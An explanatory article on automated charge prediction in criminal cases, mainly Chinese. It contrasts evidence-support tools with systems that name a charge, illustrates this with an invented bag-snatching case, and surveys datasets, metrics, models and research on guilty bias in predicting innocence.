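# Automated charge prediction in criminal courts: tools that surface evidence and systems that reach judgements

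## What is charge prediction, and how does supporting a decision differ from making it?

Charge prediction is the use of a program to name the offence, such as theft or fraud, that fits a written account of what a suspect did. Much of the research draws on Chinese criminal cases. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges already use such programs as a supplementary aid. Software that finds, sorts or checks the material in a case file can use the same techniques but leave a lawyer to name the offence. The line between the two kinds of software depends partly on who has to choose a charge, and when.

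### From police report to sentence

A criminal case usually starts with a police report. Officers record a complaint or an arrest, take statements, and collect footage and objects. A prosecutor, the lawyer who brings cases on behalf of the state, reviews this evidence and decides whether to charge the suspect, which means formally accusing them of a named crime. A non-prosecution decision ends the matter without a trial. A suspect who is charged either pleads guilty or stands trial and receives a verdict. A guilty plea or guilty verdict leads to a sentence.

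In China the police send their file and their opinion on the offence to the procuratorate, the state body that prosecutes. The procuratorate decides whether to charge. Judges, sitting with lay assessors in some trials, decide guilt and sentence. They can convict the defendant of a different crime from the one in the indictment if it fits the proven facts better. Since 2018 Chinese law has also had a general leniency procedure, which now covers most cases. The suspect admits guilt and accepts a sentence that the prosecutor proposes, and the court normally adopts both the charge and the proposed sentence.

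In England and Wales, the police charge many lesser offences themselves, while the Crown Prosecution Service decides in more serious cases, asking whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution would serve the public interest. Magistrates try the lesser cases, and in the most serious ones a jury decides guilt and a judge passes sentence. American prosecutors, many of them elected, have wider discretion over what to charge. Serious federal cases, however, normally also need the approval of a grand jury, a panel of citizens who hear the prosecutor's evidence in private. Most convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, and a defendant may agree to admit a lesser offence if the prosecutor drops a more serious one.

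Despite these differences, a prosecutor's choice of charge often goes untested. When a defendant pleads guilty or accepts a proposed sentence, courts examine the evidence less closely than they would in a contested trial, and the proposed charge influences what the defendant will accept. A program that influences the prosecutor's choice can therefore matter more than one that helps a judge write up a verdict.

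A decision not to prosecute can also mean several different things. For *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022), An, Huang and colleagues gathered non-prosecution decisions from the Chinese prosecutors' website and had two law graduates read each one. Only a small share concerned people who were truly innocent. Prosecutors had dropped many of the others for unrelated reasons, such as the suspect's death.

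### Naming a past act

An and colleagues formally define the task as choosing an appropriate charge y from a set Y of possible charges, given a case description that is a sequence of words, x = {x₁, x₂, …, xₙ}. The program can therefore use only the facts about the case that are written in x and return only the outcomes listed in Y, so it cannot answer "no crime" unless Y includes that option.

Charge prediction is one part of legal judgment prediction, a wider research task that Chen and colleagues divide into finding the law article that applies, naming the charge and estimating the punishment. In their example, a man called Deng took 50,000 yuan from a buyer in Hunan province by pretending to own timber. Article 266 of the Criminal Law applies, and the charge is fraud. The punishment is harder to estimate. Court rules in Hunan class 50,000 yuan as a "huge" sum, which puts the range at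 three to ten years. Deng had confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, and the court sentenced him to three years.

The term "charge prediction" is slightly misleading, because the program attaches a legal name to an act that is already over. Recidivism scores, such as those from the American program COMPAS, do make a forecast, since they rate how likely a person is to reoffend. Karsai (2024), in *The Use of Algorithms to Support Judicial Decision-Making in Criminal Matters*, draws a basic distinction between a criminal court's judgement of what a person did and a recidivism score, which concerns an offence that nobody has yet committed. A charge prediction program needs an account of the incident, while a recidivism score combines details about the person, such as age, with data on how other people behaved.

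### A snatched bag and a baton

An invented case shows how much can depend on which crime is charged. Outside a metro station in a Chinese city, a man pulls a handbag off a woman's shoulder and runs. She lets go at once and is uninjured. Police stop him two streets away, and he does not resist. The bag and its contents are worth 2,600 yuan. The officers find a wooden baton under his jacket. He had not taken it out, and he tells them that he works nights as a security guard and was on his way to a shift. He has no criminal record, he admits taking the bag, and the woman gets it back.

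Two charges are possible. In China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an English translation of the code, Article 267 covers forcible seizure, the open snatching of property. If the amount is "relatively large", the maximum is three years in prison, and the court may impose a fine alone. Under the same article, anyone who commits forcible seizure "with weapons" is to be convicted and punished under Article 263, the robbery article. The sentence there is three to ten years in prison, with no minimum amount required.

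Official interpretations widen the gap. Rules from 2013, reproduced in Sanglei Fakao's *2025刑法主观题常考立法解释和司法解释汇总* (2025), a bar-exam school's compilation, let each province set the threshold for a "relatively large" amount in forcible seizure between 1,000 and 3,000 yuan. If the man's province has chosen 2,000, his snatch qualifies, but it would ordinarily fall short in a province that had chosen 3,000. The rules also allow prosecutors to drop a minor case of forcible seizure if the suspect is a first offender who caused no significant injury, admits guilt and returns the property, and if one further condition holds, such as the victim's forgiveness. The man might therefore avoid trial without the baton, but with it he faces a sentencing range that begins at three years.

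It is arguable whether the baton counts as a weapon. An older version of the translation, China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), has "lethal weapons" where the newer one has "weapons", and a guard's wooden stick fits the newer wording better. The interpretation on theft, which has its own provision on carrying weapons, gives a more exact test. If the law does not ban people from carrying an object, it counts as a weapon only when it could endanger someone's safety and the thief carried it in order to break the law. If a prosecutor reasons the same way about snatching, the charge depends on why the man had the baton that evening, and his employer's shift roster may be the best evidence of that.

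### What software could hand to the prosecutor

Software could be used at several points in this case. The table lists its possible functions from the most modest to the most far-reaching, and every output shown is invented.

| Function | What the prosecutor would receive |
|---|---|
| Search | Every passage in the file that mentions the baton: the officers' inventory, the suspect's interview and a few seconds of station footage |
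| Summarise | One page on the evening's events, with a link from each sentence to the statement or clip behind it |
| Flag a gap | A note that the file contains no shift roster, and that nobody asked the woman whether she saw the baton |
| List possible charges | Robbery, 71%; forcible seizure, 24%; theft, 5% |
| Recommend one charge | "Robbery, Article 263", with reasons and a draft indictment |
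| Issue the charge | A copy of an indictment that the system has already filed |

Ordinary legal software already handles the simpler tasks. CJTTEC's *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Criminal Courts*, a brief from an American criminal-justice technology programme, describes e-discovery tools, which help lawyers find relevant items in large sets of electronic documents, and programs that transcribe audio or blank out parts of a video. It divides the work AI can help with into performing tasks and making decisions, and urges caution with any system that offers courts a recommendation or a prediction.

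An evidence-support tool finds, summarises, organises or checks material for a legal worker, and may flag gaps in it, but does not output a conclusion about charge, guilt or sentence. A judgement-making system outputs a charge, verdict or sentence, either as a recommendation or as a binding decision. A system that only recommends a charge still belongs in this second group, even though a human can reject the recommendation.

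Some scholars would count more systems as decision support. *The use of AI tools in criminal courts* (Franssen, 2023) classes programs that predict the outcome of a case as aids to human judges, and puts systems that could replace judges in a separate category, "robot judges". Under this scheme, software that recommended a robbery charge would still be an aid. This is a commonsense classification, since a judge who can reject the recommendation keeps some power over the decision. Legal definitions, such as the EU's category of high-risk systems, divide the field differently.

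The reason for drawing the line earlier is that a program that arrives at "robbery" has already treated the guard's baton as a weapon, and so has answered the hardest question of the case for the prosecutor. Lawyers call this step subsumption, which means bringing the particular facts under the general words of a rule. Karsai splits the work of a criminal trial into eight parts and asks whether software could do each one. Image recognition may help to establish facts, a program may check that a document has all its compulsory parts, and language models may compose text. Karsai rules out subsumption entirely, and gives "with weapon" as one example of an offence element that AI cannot handle.

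Karsai justifies this boundary by arguing that AI cannot understand the meaning of legal texts. As a claim about ability, that is harder to defend now, since a current language model can set out both readings of "weapon" and argue for either. But the boundary does not depend on that claim, because the law assigns subsumption to the prosecutor, however well a program could do it.

### Why the boundary is not clean

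A tool that only summarises evidence can still build a legal judgement into its wording. In the bag case, a summarising program might write "the suspect, armed with a baton, seized the bag" or "officers later found a baton under the suspect's jacket". Neither sentence names a crime, but An and colleagues use the phrase "armed with a baton" as the addition that should turn a description of forcible seizure into one of robbery, reasoning that being armed puts the victim under coercion. A prosecutor who read only the first sentence would already be close to a robbery charge. Karsai quotes the legal scholar S. Tober, who argues that people already have the rule in mind when they decide how to describe a fact. The links in the summary matter because they let the prosecutor check the inventory and see that the baton stayed under the jacket.

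Flagging gaps has a milder form of the same problem. A missing shift roster counts as a gap only if someone is already considering a robbery charge, so the tool's builder has to decide which charges to check the file against. A tool that checked only for robbery might never point out that nobody had asked the woman whether she forgave the man, and her answer could decide whether a charge of forcible seizure goes ahead.

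A ranked list of charges is on the borderline between supporting a decision and making it. The prosecutor still has to choose, and the list can bring up an offence that a tired reader of the file had overlooked. But the program has already weighed the facts for each charge, and the order shows the result. A list with "Robbery, 71%" at the top is hard to distinguish from a recommendation of robbery with two alternatives. The percentages can also mislead, because they look like a measure of how strong the evidence is but may only reflect how often similar wording went with a robbery charge in past cases.

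How close such a list comes to making a judgement depends on details that a product description may not mention: whether the list can include "no charge", whether the prosecutor sees it before or after forming a view of the file, and what the prosecutor must do to disagree with it. Franssen notes that Chinese judges have to explain themselves in writing when they depart from the findings of their court system's software. Under a rule like that, the top entry on a prosecutor's list would work as a recommendation whatever its label.

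The program could instead support the decision more than make it. It could drop the percentages, list the offences in the order they appear in the criminal code, and show what the prosecution would have to prove for each one and what the file contains on that point. For forcible seizure, it would show the valuation of 2,600 yuan and the provincial threshold of 2,000. For robbery, it would show the baton, the suspect's account of his night shift, and a blank where the roster should be. The program would still exercise some judgement in choosing which offences to show, but the prosecutor would have to decide what the baton was for.

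## How does a model turn a description of facts into a charge?

A charge prediction program takes in the bag case as a string of words and puts out a number for each possible charge. The task is a form of classification, like sorting email into spam and ordinary mail, except that there may be two hundred categories. The program converts the text x into a list of numbers that represents its content. From that list it computes a score sₗ for every charge l in the set Y, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

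oₗ = exp(sₗ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Here oₗ is the probability of charge l, and exp(sₗ) is the exponential of its score, which is always positive. The sum runs over every charge k in Y, so the probabilities add up to one even when none of the charges fits the facts. If Y held only three charges, scores of 3.0 for robbery, 1.9 for forcible seizure and 0.35 for theft would give the 71%, 24% and 5% in the prosecutor's invented list.

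The program learns its scores from past cases. *Creating Auxiliary Representations from Charge Definitions for Criminal Charge Prediction*, a 2019 paper with that title, gives the usual measure of error, cross-entropy:

Loss = −Σᵢ Σₗ yᵢₗ log(oᵢₗ)

The first sum covers the training cases i and the second covers the charges l. The term yᵢₗ is 1 if the court recorded charge l in case i and 0 otherwise, so only the recorded charge adds to the loss. The term oᵢₗ is the probability the program assigned to that charge. With the probabilities above, the bag case adds 0.34 if the court recorded robbery, 1.43 if it recorded forcible seizure and 3.00 if it recorded theft. Training lowers the total by repeatedly making small changes to the program's internal numbers.

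This formula does not refer to the elements of an offence. A program can lower its loss by learning that the word "baton" often appears in robbery cases, whether or not it represents why carrying one matters. The formula also treats the recorded charge as correct, so a program that scores perfectly matches past courts' decisions, including any that were wrong.

Some defendants face several charges. *Learning to Predict Charges for Criminal Cases with Legal Basis* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2017) describes a program trained to give each of a defendant's m charges a probability of 1/m. The program reports every charge with a probability above 0.4. Since the probabilities add up to one, it can report at most two charges. If a defendant was convicted on three charges, a perfectly trained program would give each a probability of one third and report none of them. This had little effect on the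 test results, because fewer than 4% of the cases had more than one charge.

### The data, and why accuracy misleads

Much of the research depends on one dataset, which Xiao, Zhong and colleagues describe in *CAIL2018* (2018). They began with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online, a public database. They kept only judgments with a single defendant and dropped charges that appeared fewer than 30 times, such as insulting the national flag. That left 2,676,075 cases covering 202 charges and 183 law articles. Chinese judgments follow a standard layout, so simple pattern-matching could separate the facts in each one from the article, the charge and the prison term. *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) describes a competition on this data. Its final test used 35,922 new documents, which the organisers collected after the entrants had settled on their final models.

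The task is easier than a prosecutor's because the facts come from finished judgments. The court has already heard the evidence, decided which account to believe and left out much that was irrelevant to its decision. A judgment convicting the bag snatcher of robbery would have to mention the baton, while one convicting him of forcible seizure might not. Every case also has a recorded charge, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether a model recognises a suspect who should not be charged.

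The ten most common charges account for 79.0% of the cases in CAIL2018, and the ten rarest for 0.12%. Accuracy, the share of cases in which the program names the recorded charge, can therefore be high even if the program fails on most charges.

Suppose that a test contains 90 thefts and 10 robberies, and that a program always answers "theft". Its accuracy is 90%. A fairer measure starts by scoring each charge separately:

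F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the program's "theft" answers that are right, and recall is the share of real thefts that it labels as theft. For theft, precision is 0.90 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. The program finds no robberies, so its F1 for robbery is 0. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, about 0.47. A second program that finds six of the ten robberies but mislabels six thefts as robbery also has an accuracy of 90%, but its macro-F1 is about 0.74. Micro-F1 pools all the answers before computing precision and recall, so, like accuracy, it mostly reflects the common charges.

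Xiao and colleagues had the same problem in their first tests. A convolutional network, which looks for informative short phrases, predicted the right charge in 97.6% of cases, but its average recall across the charges was only 21.4%. A simpler program that used weighted word counts had a lower accuracy, 94.0%, but its average recall was 56.2%, which makes it the better choice for anyone interested in the rarer offences.

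### Methods from 2017 to 2024

Words such as "stealing" can point to the wrong charge. Luo and colleagues describe a judgment in which a man was caught stealing a vehicle battery and wounded the owner with a knife while trying to escape. The court convicted him of robbery, citing Articles 263 and 269. To reach that result, a program has to give enough weight to the knife attack, and access to the relevant articles helps.

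Their network processes each sentence forwards and backwards and produces a list of numbers hₜ for every word t, which reflects the words around it. A mechanism called attention then combines the words into one representation g:

g = Σₜ αₜhₜ

The weights αₜ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Training can raise the weight of "knife" and lower that of the date. The network repeats this weighting to combine sentences into a document. 321 simple classifiers, one for each law article in the data, pick out the twenty articles most likely to apply. A second attention mechanism weights those articles according to the facts. The network joins its representations of the facts and the articles and passes the result to softmax.

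Retrieving articles helped slightly. Macro-F1 was 78.9% with the facts alone and 80.5% for the full network, compared with 61.1% for a word-count program. When the researchers supplied the articles that the court had actually cited, macro-F1 rose to 95.4%. Those citations make the task much easier, because a citation of Article 263, for example, nearly identifies the charge as robbery.

The same team also tested the network on 100 news reports of crimes, for which three law students had chosen the charges. The network's micro-F1 fell from 90.2% on judgments to 79.1% on news, while the word-count program's fell from 85.0% to 57.3%. Reporters use different words from judges, and this small test suggests that scores on judgments overstate how well a program would do on a witness's statement or a police report.

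In 2018 Zhong and colleagues published TopJudge, which predicts the law article, the charge and the prison term together. *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024), a survey, describes its structure as a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of steps joined by one-way arrows that never loop back. The article prediction feeds into the charge prediction, and both feed into the prison term. If a is the article, c the charge and t the term, the order corresponds to splitting one hard probability into three easier ones:

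p(a, c, t | x) = p(a | x) × p(c | x, a) × p(t | x, a, c)

This follows the order in which judges are supposed to reason, but an early mistake can cause later ones. If the first step picks Article 267 for the bag case and the court used Article 263, the program is likely to get the charge and the sentence wrong too. *Legal Judgment Prediction via Multi-Perspective Bi-Feedback Network* (2019) raised the related objection that TopJudge had no way to use the predicted charge to check the predicted article.

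Hu and colleagues, also in 2018, worked on rare charges. They labelled charges with a small set of legal attributes meant to separate easily confused charges. *Few-Shot Domain Adaptation for Charge Prediction on Unprofessional Descriptions* (2023) describes these attributes as a mapping between the facts and the charges. According to *Unsupervised Law Article Mining based on Deep Pre-Trained Language Representation Models* (2021), the team found the confusable pairs by checking which charges an existing model mixed up. An attribute might be whether the offender used violence. A program can learn to detect violence from thousands of common cases, then use that to help recognise a rare charge with only a few dozen.

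Researchers continued to treat similar charges as a distinct problem. *Knowledge-aware Method for Confusing Charge Prediction* (2020) set aside 80,000 cases covering 86 easily confused charges as a separate test. A model called LADAN, from the same year, was designed to learn what distinguishes one law article from similar ones and to look for those features in the facts.

The next models were trained to fill in missing words across a large body of legal documents before they were trained to predict charges from labelled cases. Lawformer, published in 2021, did this with long Chinese legal documents. Ordinary models of the time compared every word with every other, which takes a lot of computation in a long text. Lawformer mostly compared each word with its neighbours, and compared only a few selected positions with the whole document. It was released with a new dataset, CAIL-Long. *A Survey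 on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) reports that the dataset contains 1,129,053 criminal cases and 1,099,605 civil ones.

### Language models that look up the law

A large language model writes its answer as text and does not need a fixed list of charges. Its training data includes a great deal of law, but it may reproduce a provision inaccurately or use an outdated version. Many systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore add retrieval, in which a search engine finds relevant statutes, earlier cases or sentencing rules and passes them to the model along with the facts.

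The extra sources matter most for predicting prison terms. Chen and colleagues' system for this task can search 51,784 statutes, about 10.7 million criminal judgments, 200 local sentencing guidelines and roughly 1,200 law books. It writes an analysis, lists the factors that affect the sentence, searches when it lacks information, and continues with the results. In training, most of its reward is for a correct answer, and a fifth is for identifying the sentencing factors well, as judged by another language model. In Deng's timber fraud case, it found the Hunan rule on amounts and predicted three years, the same term the court gave. An earlier retrieval system missed the rule and suggested one to two years.

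Results over whole test sets were more modest. With prison terms divided into ten ranges, the system picked the right range in 46.2% of CAIL2018 cases, compared with 42.1% for a word-count program. On a second dataset, used only for testing, the gap was wider, at 44.3% against 33.2%. Prison terms are hard to predict partly because two judges may punish the same conduct differently, and the facts do not show who the judge was. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, studied French child-custody rulings, which are civil cases, and found that models trained on a single judge's decisions reached F1 scores of up to 92.9%, against 82.6% for a model trained on many judges' decisions.

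Retrieval can also reduce accuracy. *LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model the correct legal context, then added documents that looked plausible but did not apply. Charge accuracy fell from 42.8% to 34.9% with two irrelevant documents and to 29.8% with six. Since the model still had the correct context, the extra documents must have misled it.

LegalGraphRAG organises the law before searching it. One layer of its database links past cases to the articles and offences in their judgments. Another describes each case by the defendant, the conduct, the victim and the state of mind, leaving out dates and places, and groups similar cases. A third links each article to its official interpretations and to a checklist of conditions, such as whether the defendant is an adult.

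Three agents then work through a case. Each is a language model with a set role that can use tools and pass on its results. The Researcher looks for similar cases, searches the groups they belong to, and collects cases for the charges that seem likely at first sight. The Auditor goes through the checklist for each article and removes articles whose conditions the facts do not meet, along with the cases attached to them. The Adjudicator uses what is left to name the charge, and cites its sources. In the bag case, a checklist for Article 263 might include whether the man carried a weapon, and a linked interpretation could supply the test of why he carried it.

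Removing LegalGraphRAG's layered database cut its accuracy from 40.9% to 33.7%, and removing the Auditor cut it to 37.5%. Both parts helped, but a system that predicts the right charge in about four cases out of ten is not much use to a prosecutor. The citations may be the more practical gain, because other retrieval systems often predicted the right charge without finding the evidence to support it, and LegalGraphRAG did so less often.

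### An agent that learns to search

LegalGraphRAG passes a case through a fixed series of steps. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that can change its approach as it works. The agent writes down its reasoning, sends a query to one of four collections (law articles, precedents, judicial interpretations or sentencing guidelines), reads the results and reasons again. It can repeat this several times before naming the article, the charge and the prison term.

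Badly worded queries were the main source of failure. Agents tended to settle on a charge early and then keep searching for material about it. In one example, a defendant borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Searching for the elements of fraud is little help, because whether this is fraud or theft depends on what the victim intended when handing over the phone. A better query includes the borrowing and the flight, the question of whether the victim gave up the property, and the names of both offences.

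To teach the agent to write useful search queries, the researchers had it attempt each training case several times, and rewrote some of its queries partway through to see whether the result improved. The agent then learned to imitate the attempts that got the law article, the charge and the prison term all right. A stronger language model compared good and bad attempts at the same case and wrote criteria for a useful query, such as including the sum of money when searching for the prison term. Next, reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for correct answers and for queries that met the criteria. After each round, the stronger model revised the criteria using the agent's latest attempts.

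Yang and colleagues compared the agent with older methods on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases, chosen so that common charges did not dominate. The table gives some of their results, in per cent. BERT is a general language model from 2018. Qwen3-8B and Qwen-Max are a small and a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and both answered without searching in this comparison.

| System | Charge accuracy | Charge macro-F1 | Prison-term accuracy |
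|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 71.8 | 63.6 | 20.1 |
| Lawformer | 73.3 | 64.3 | 20.5 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 76.4 | 68.7 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 34.6 | 8.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 76.4 | 67.9 | 10.5 |
| LegalEvolver, built on Qwen3-8B | 79.4 | 71.9 | 22.1 |

LegalEvolver raised the charge accuracy of Qwen3-8B by more than 22 points, but it beat BERT, a much older and smaller model, by only three points. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the query criteria reached 78.2%, about one point below LegalEvolver. On 1,000 cases that difference could be chance, although LegalEvolver also did better on the other measures. Because LegalEvolver runs on a small model, these results are a poor guide to how much the same training could help the largest ones.

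A convolutional network scored 97.6% in 2018 on a test full of common charges, so the 79.4% does not represent a decline. It also can't be compared with the scores for LegalGraphRAG. Qwen3-8B on its own got between 26% and 32% of charges right across the crime types in that system's CAIL2018 tests, and 57% in the test that produced the 79.4%, so the tests must differ a great deal. The prison-term figures also come from differently selected cases, and the 46.2% in the sentencing study covered only 42 charges.

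### Several defendants, several charges

CAIL2018 leaves out cases with more than one defendant, which are common in practice. To see how much this matters, Wang, Pei and colleagues (*MultiJustice*, 2025) collected 20,000 Chinese cases, split equally into four groups by whether they had one or several defendants and one or several charges. They trained and tested five models on each group, and InternLM2, a Chinese language model, performed best.

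| Cases | Lawformer, charge accuracy | InternLM2, charge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One defendant, one charge | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| Several defendants, one charge | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| One defendant, several charges | 52.0% | 80.2% |
| Several defendants, several charges | 34.8% | 56.2% |

Extra defendants alone had little effect on performance. Extra charges hurt Lawformer badly, and the combination hurt both models, probably because a model then has to work out who did what as well as which crime each act constitutes. InternLM2's F1 score fell from 85.3% to 80.8%, much less than its accuracy did. It apparently found most of the right charges in the hardest group but often left one out or added one. That could be good enough for a list that a lawyer will check, but wrongly adding a charge to an indictment is a serious error.

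LegalEvolver scored higher on a test with several defendants (84.4%) than on its single-defendant test. This is consistent with the MultiJustice results, because the two tests contain different mixes of charges, and MultiJustice found that additional defendants lowered scores by only a few points when there was one charge.

### Writing the whole judgment

Naming a charge is a small part of what a court writes. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on writing the reasoning and the ruling for 3,462 real Chinese cases, 1,022 of them criminal. Another language model extracted the charges, articles, fines and other details from each text, and fixed formulas compared them with the real judgment.

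The seven general-purpose models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 0.960 and 0.977 for F1 on charges. The best score for citing the right law articles was only 0.746, and the best for recognising whether the court had treated a defendant as a repeat offender was 0.753. For fines and prison terms, the researchers measured how close the predicted figure b was to the real figure a:

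similarity = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

A prediction of 36 months scores 0.75 when the actual sentence is 48 months. The best average score was 0.786 for the main punishment and 0.611 for fines. Near misses earn partial credit, so these scores look higher than the accuracy figures for prison terms, which count a prediction as correct only if it falls in the right range.

The scores for charges need more caution. The models received the court's findings of fact and also a background section, which summarises the claims, defences or charges that the parties raised at the start of the case. In a criminal case, this section can include the prosecution's accusation. A model could then score very well by repeating the prosecutor's charge, which courts usually accept. No such summary exists when the prosecutor is still deciding between robbery and forcible seizure.

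## Can a model that names the right charge tell when someone should not be charged?

Before choosing between robbery and forcible seizure, the prosecutor in the bag case has to decide whether to charge the man at all. High scores in charge prediction are weak evidence that a program can help with that decision. Most of the programs were trained on cases that ended in a conviction, and on accounts of the facts that a court wrote after deciding the case. Tests that include innocent suspects and dropped cases are more recent, and models have done much worse on them.

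### Cases that never reach the data

Before trial, Chinese prosecutors filter out cases with weak evidence or no crime, and the courts convict nearly all the defendants in the rest. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts the acquittal rate in publicly prosecuted cases at under 0.1% in every year since 2010.

Suppose that 100,000 defendants stand trial and the courts acquit 90. A program that always answers "guilty" is right in 99.91% of these cases but misses all 90 acquittals. Training on such data pushes a model towards the same answer, because the loss adds up errors over all the cases and the acquittals contribute little to the total. The low acquittal rate may mean that prosecutors choose their cases well, but it could also mean that courts rarely disagree with them, in which case a model trained on the verdicts would rarely disagree either.

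CAIL2018 contains no acquittals at all, so a model trained on it never sees a case where no charge is right.

### Facts written after the verdict

The text used to describe the cases causes a separate problem. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers whose stated aim was to predict court decisions, 78 of them about China. Most of the papers took their facts from the final judgment, which no lawyer has while the case is still open.

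The facts in a judgment are a poor substitute for what people knew beforehand, partly because the court leaves things out. During the case, each side also revises its account in reply to the other, and witnesses depart from their earlier statements. Mahari, Ash and colleagues (2023) add in *The Law and NLP* that judges typically write the facts with an outcome in mind, so their account is not neutral. A judgment convicting the bag snatcher of robbery might dismiss his story about the night shift in half a sentence, while the police interview would contain the whole story, recorded before anyone had decided whether to believe it.

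*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) proposes starting from the evidence, which the parties have mostly collected before the trial or early in it, rather than from legal facts. The paper defines legal facts as the facts a judge finds proved after the parties have presented and challenged the evidence. These facts usually become final only with the judgment, so a program that needs them as input usually cannot predict the judgment in advance.

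Only 12 of the 171 papers that Medvedeva and McBride reviewed used data suitable for forecasting a decision, and only seven of those used text. The best evidence of how much this affects scores comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which publishes summaries of some complaints before it rules on them. A model scored an F1 of 0.92 on facts from the court's final judgments and 0.64 on the earlier summaries. Human rights complaints differ from criminal files, so the gap for charge prediction could be larger or smaller. Scores also fell when Luo and colleagues moved from judgments to news reports.

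Final judgments can still be useful for training. Medvedeva and McBride accept that use, as long as the model is tested only on material that existed before the decision.

### Knives, batons and missing elements

An and colleagues ran an early test of whether charge prediction models could recognise innocence. They took their standard from the Four Elements Theory, which nearly all Chinese criminal judges use to justify their decisions. Under this theory, a crime must have all four elements: a subject (a person who can bear criminal responsibility), an object (the interest that the law protects), harmful conduct and a guilty mental state. For theft, these are a person aged 16 or over, someone's property, stealing a large amount or stealing repeatedly, and the intention to keep what was taken.

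In one example, a wallet slips out of a bus passenger's pocket. The person in the next seat picks it up and gets off to return it, but can't find the owner, who has meanwhile called the police. The officers arrest the finder on suspicion of theft. Three of the elements of theft are arguably present, but the finder never meant to keep the wallet.

The researchers searched non-prosecution decisions and found 462 cases in which the suspect was truly innocent. They added these to CAIL2018 and set aside a fifth of them, about 92, for testing. The best model, Lawformer, predicted the right outcome in 91.0% of the combined test cases, and BERT did so in 90.4%. Most of the test cases were convictions, so these figures are a poor measure of how well the models recognised innocent suspects, and the researchers designed two further experiments.

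The first experiment tested whether a model would change the charge when a small added detail turned one crime into another. The researchers took 200 descriptions of forcible seizure and added that the offender was "armed with a knife" or "armed with a baton". Either addition should have changed the answer to robbery. They did the same with 200 descriptions of theft, adding that the thief hurt his pursuers with a switchblade or sprayed security guards with pepper. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model wrongly kept the original charge.

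| Model | Seizure, knife added | Seizure, baton added | Theft, switchblade added | Theft, pepper spray added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 45.5 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 63.5 |
| Model with legal attributes (2018) | 91.0 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| BERT | 14.5 | 88.0 | 26.0 | 88.0 |
| Lawformer | 48.0 | 84.0 | 33.5 | 59.5 |

BERT detected the knife in most cases but the baton in very few. Knives, unlike batons, are common in robbery judgments, so BERT had probably learned a familiar phrase but not the rule about weapons. The model with legal attributes did badly throughout. It had only ten attributes for about two hundred charges, too few to represent distinctions like this one.

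Legal ambiguity can't explain a gap of more than 70 points. As in the bag case, it is debatable whether carrying a baton always makes the crime robbery, since the added phrase doesn't say why the offender had it. But spraying guards with pepper is clearly violence, and BERT missed that just as often.

In the second experiment, law graduates labelled every sentence in 685 cases with the elements it described. The researchers then deleted all the sentences about one element and reran the models. Under the theory, the models should predict "innocent" for every shortened case. Lawformer kept the same charge in 92% of cases when the subject was missing, 88% without the mental state, 84% without the object and 71% without the conduct. The probability it gave to "innocent" rose, but seldom by enough to change the answer.

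Some of those failures are understandable. A text that omits a suspect's age doesn't imply that the suspect is a child, and most readers would assume an adult. The result for conduct is harder to justify, because the model still named the original crime in seven cases out of ten without a description of the harmful act. It must have relied on other clues that tend to accompany that crime.

### Innocent defendants made by editing

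The models in those experiments date from 2021 or earlier. *Beyond Guilt* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested large language models, including DISC-LawLLM, which had extra training on Chinese legal tasks. DISC-LawLLM named the right outcome in 61.07% of guilty cases and in none of the not-guilty ones. The judgment-prediction examples in its extra training all had guilty verdicts, and the researchers suspect that it learned to predict a guilty verdict every time.

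Real acquittals are scarce, so Zhang and colleagues produced their own. They had a language model edit half of the cases in three existing collections so that the defendant was no longer guilty. The edits followed a three-step theory of crime, which German and Japanese lawyers also use:

- Some edits removed an element of the offence. In an illegal logging case, the volume of timber fell below the legal minimum of 10 cubic metres, to 3.
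- Others supplied a justification, such as self-defence.
- The rest changed the defendant, for example into a child below the age of criminal responsibility or someone whose mental illness prevented them from controlling their actions.

Five annotators checked samples over five rounds and corrected edits that made no sense. The researchers still treated deaf, mute and blind defendants as not responsible, which is legally doubtful. Under Chinese law, a court may reduce or waive the punishment of a deaf-mute or blind offender, but the offender is still guilty.

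The edits were meant to make innocence clear, so a score of zero is worse than it would be on borderline cases. Training seems able to fix this fault. Qwen2-7B, a small general model, got 29.8% of all the cases right when asked only for a charge, and 50.7% when it also had to answer separate questions about justification and responsibility. After training on 1,120 cases, half of them edited, it got 87.0% right.

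The improvement carried over only partly to cases from other collections, where the trained model got 68.0% and 56.3% right. Half of the defendants in each collection were innocent, so a program that acquitted everyone would score 50%. A version trained without the separate questions scored 52.5% on the smaller collection, with an F1 of only 8.2%. These scores are consistent with a model that had shifted from usually convicting to usually acquitting.

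*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) adds a defence lawyer agent, whose prompt sets out legal doctrines that could lead to an acquittal. On cases drawn from CAIL2018, the rate of wrongful guilty answers fell by 42.5 percentage points for a Qwen model, 31.1 for Gemma and 20.0 for Llama, compared with one of the study's baselines. The method also helped a small Qwen model with real acquittals, including those where the evidence had been insufficient. With Llama, however, a plain debate between agents produced a rate 20 points lower than the defence lawyer did. The measure covers only innocent defendants, so a system that acquitted everyone would get a perfect score.

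### Four outcomes for one file

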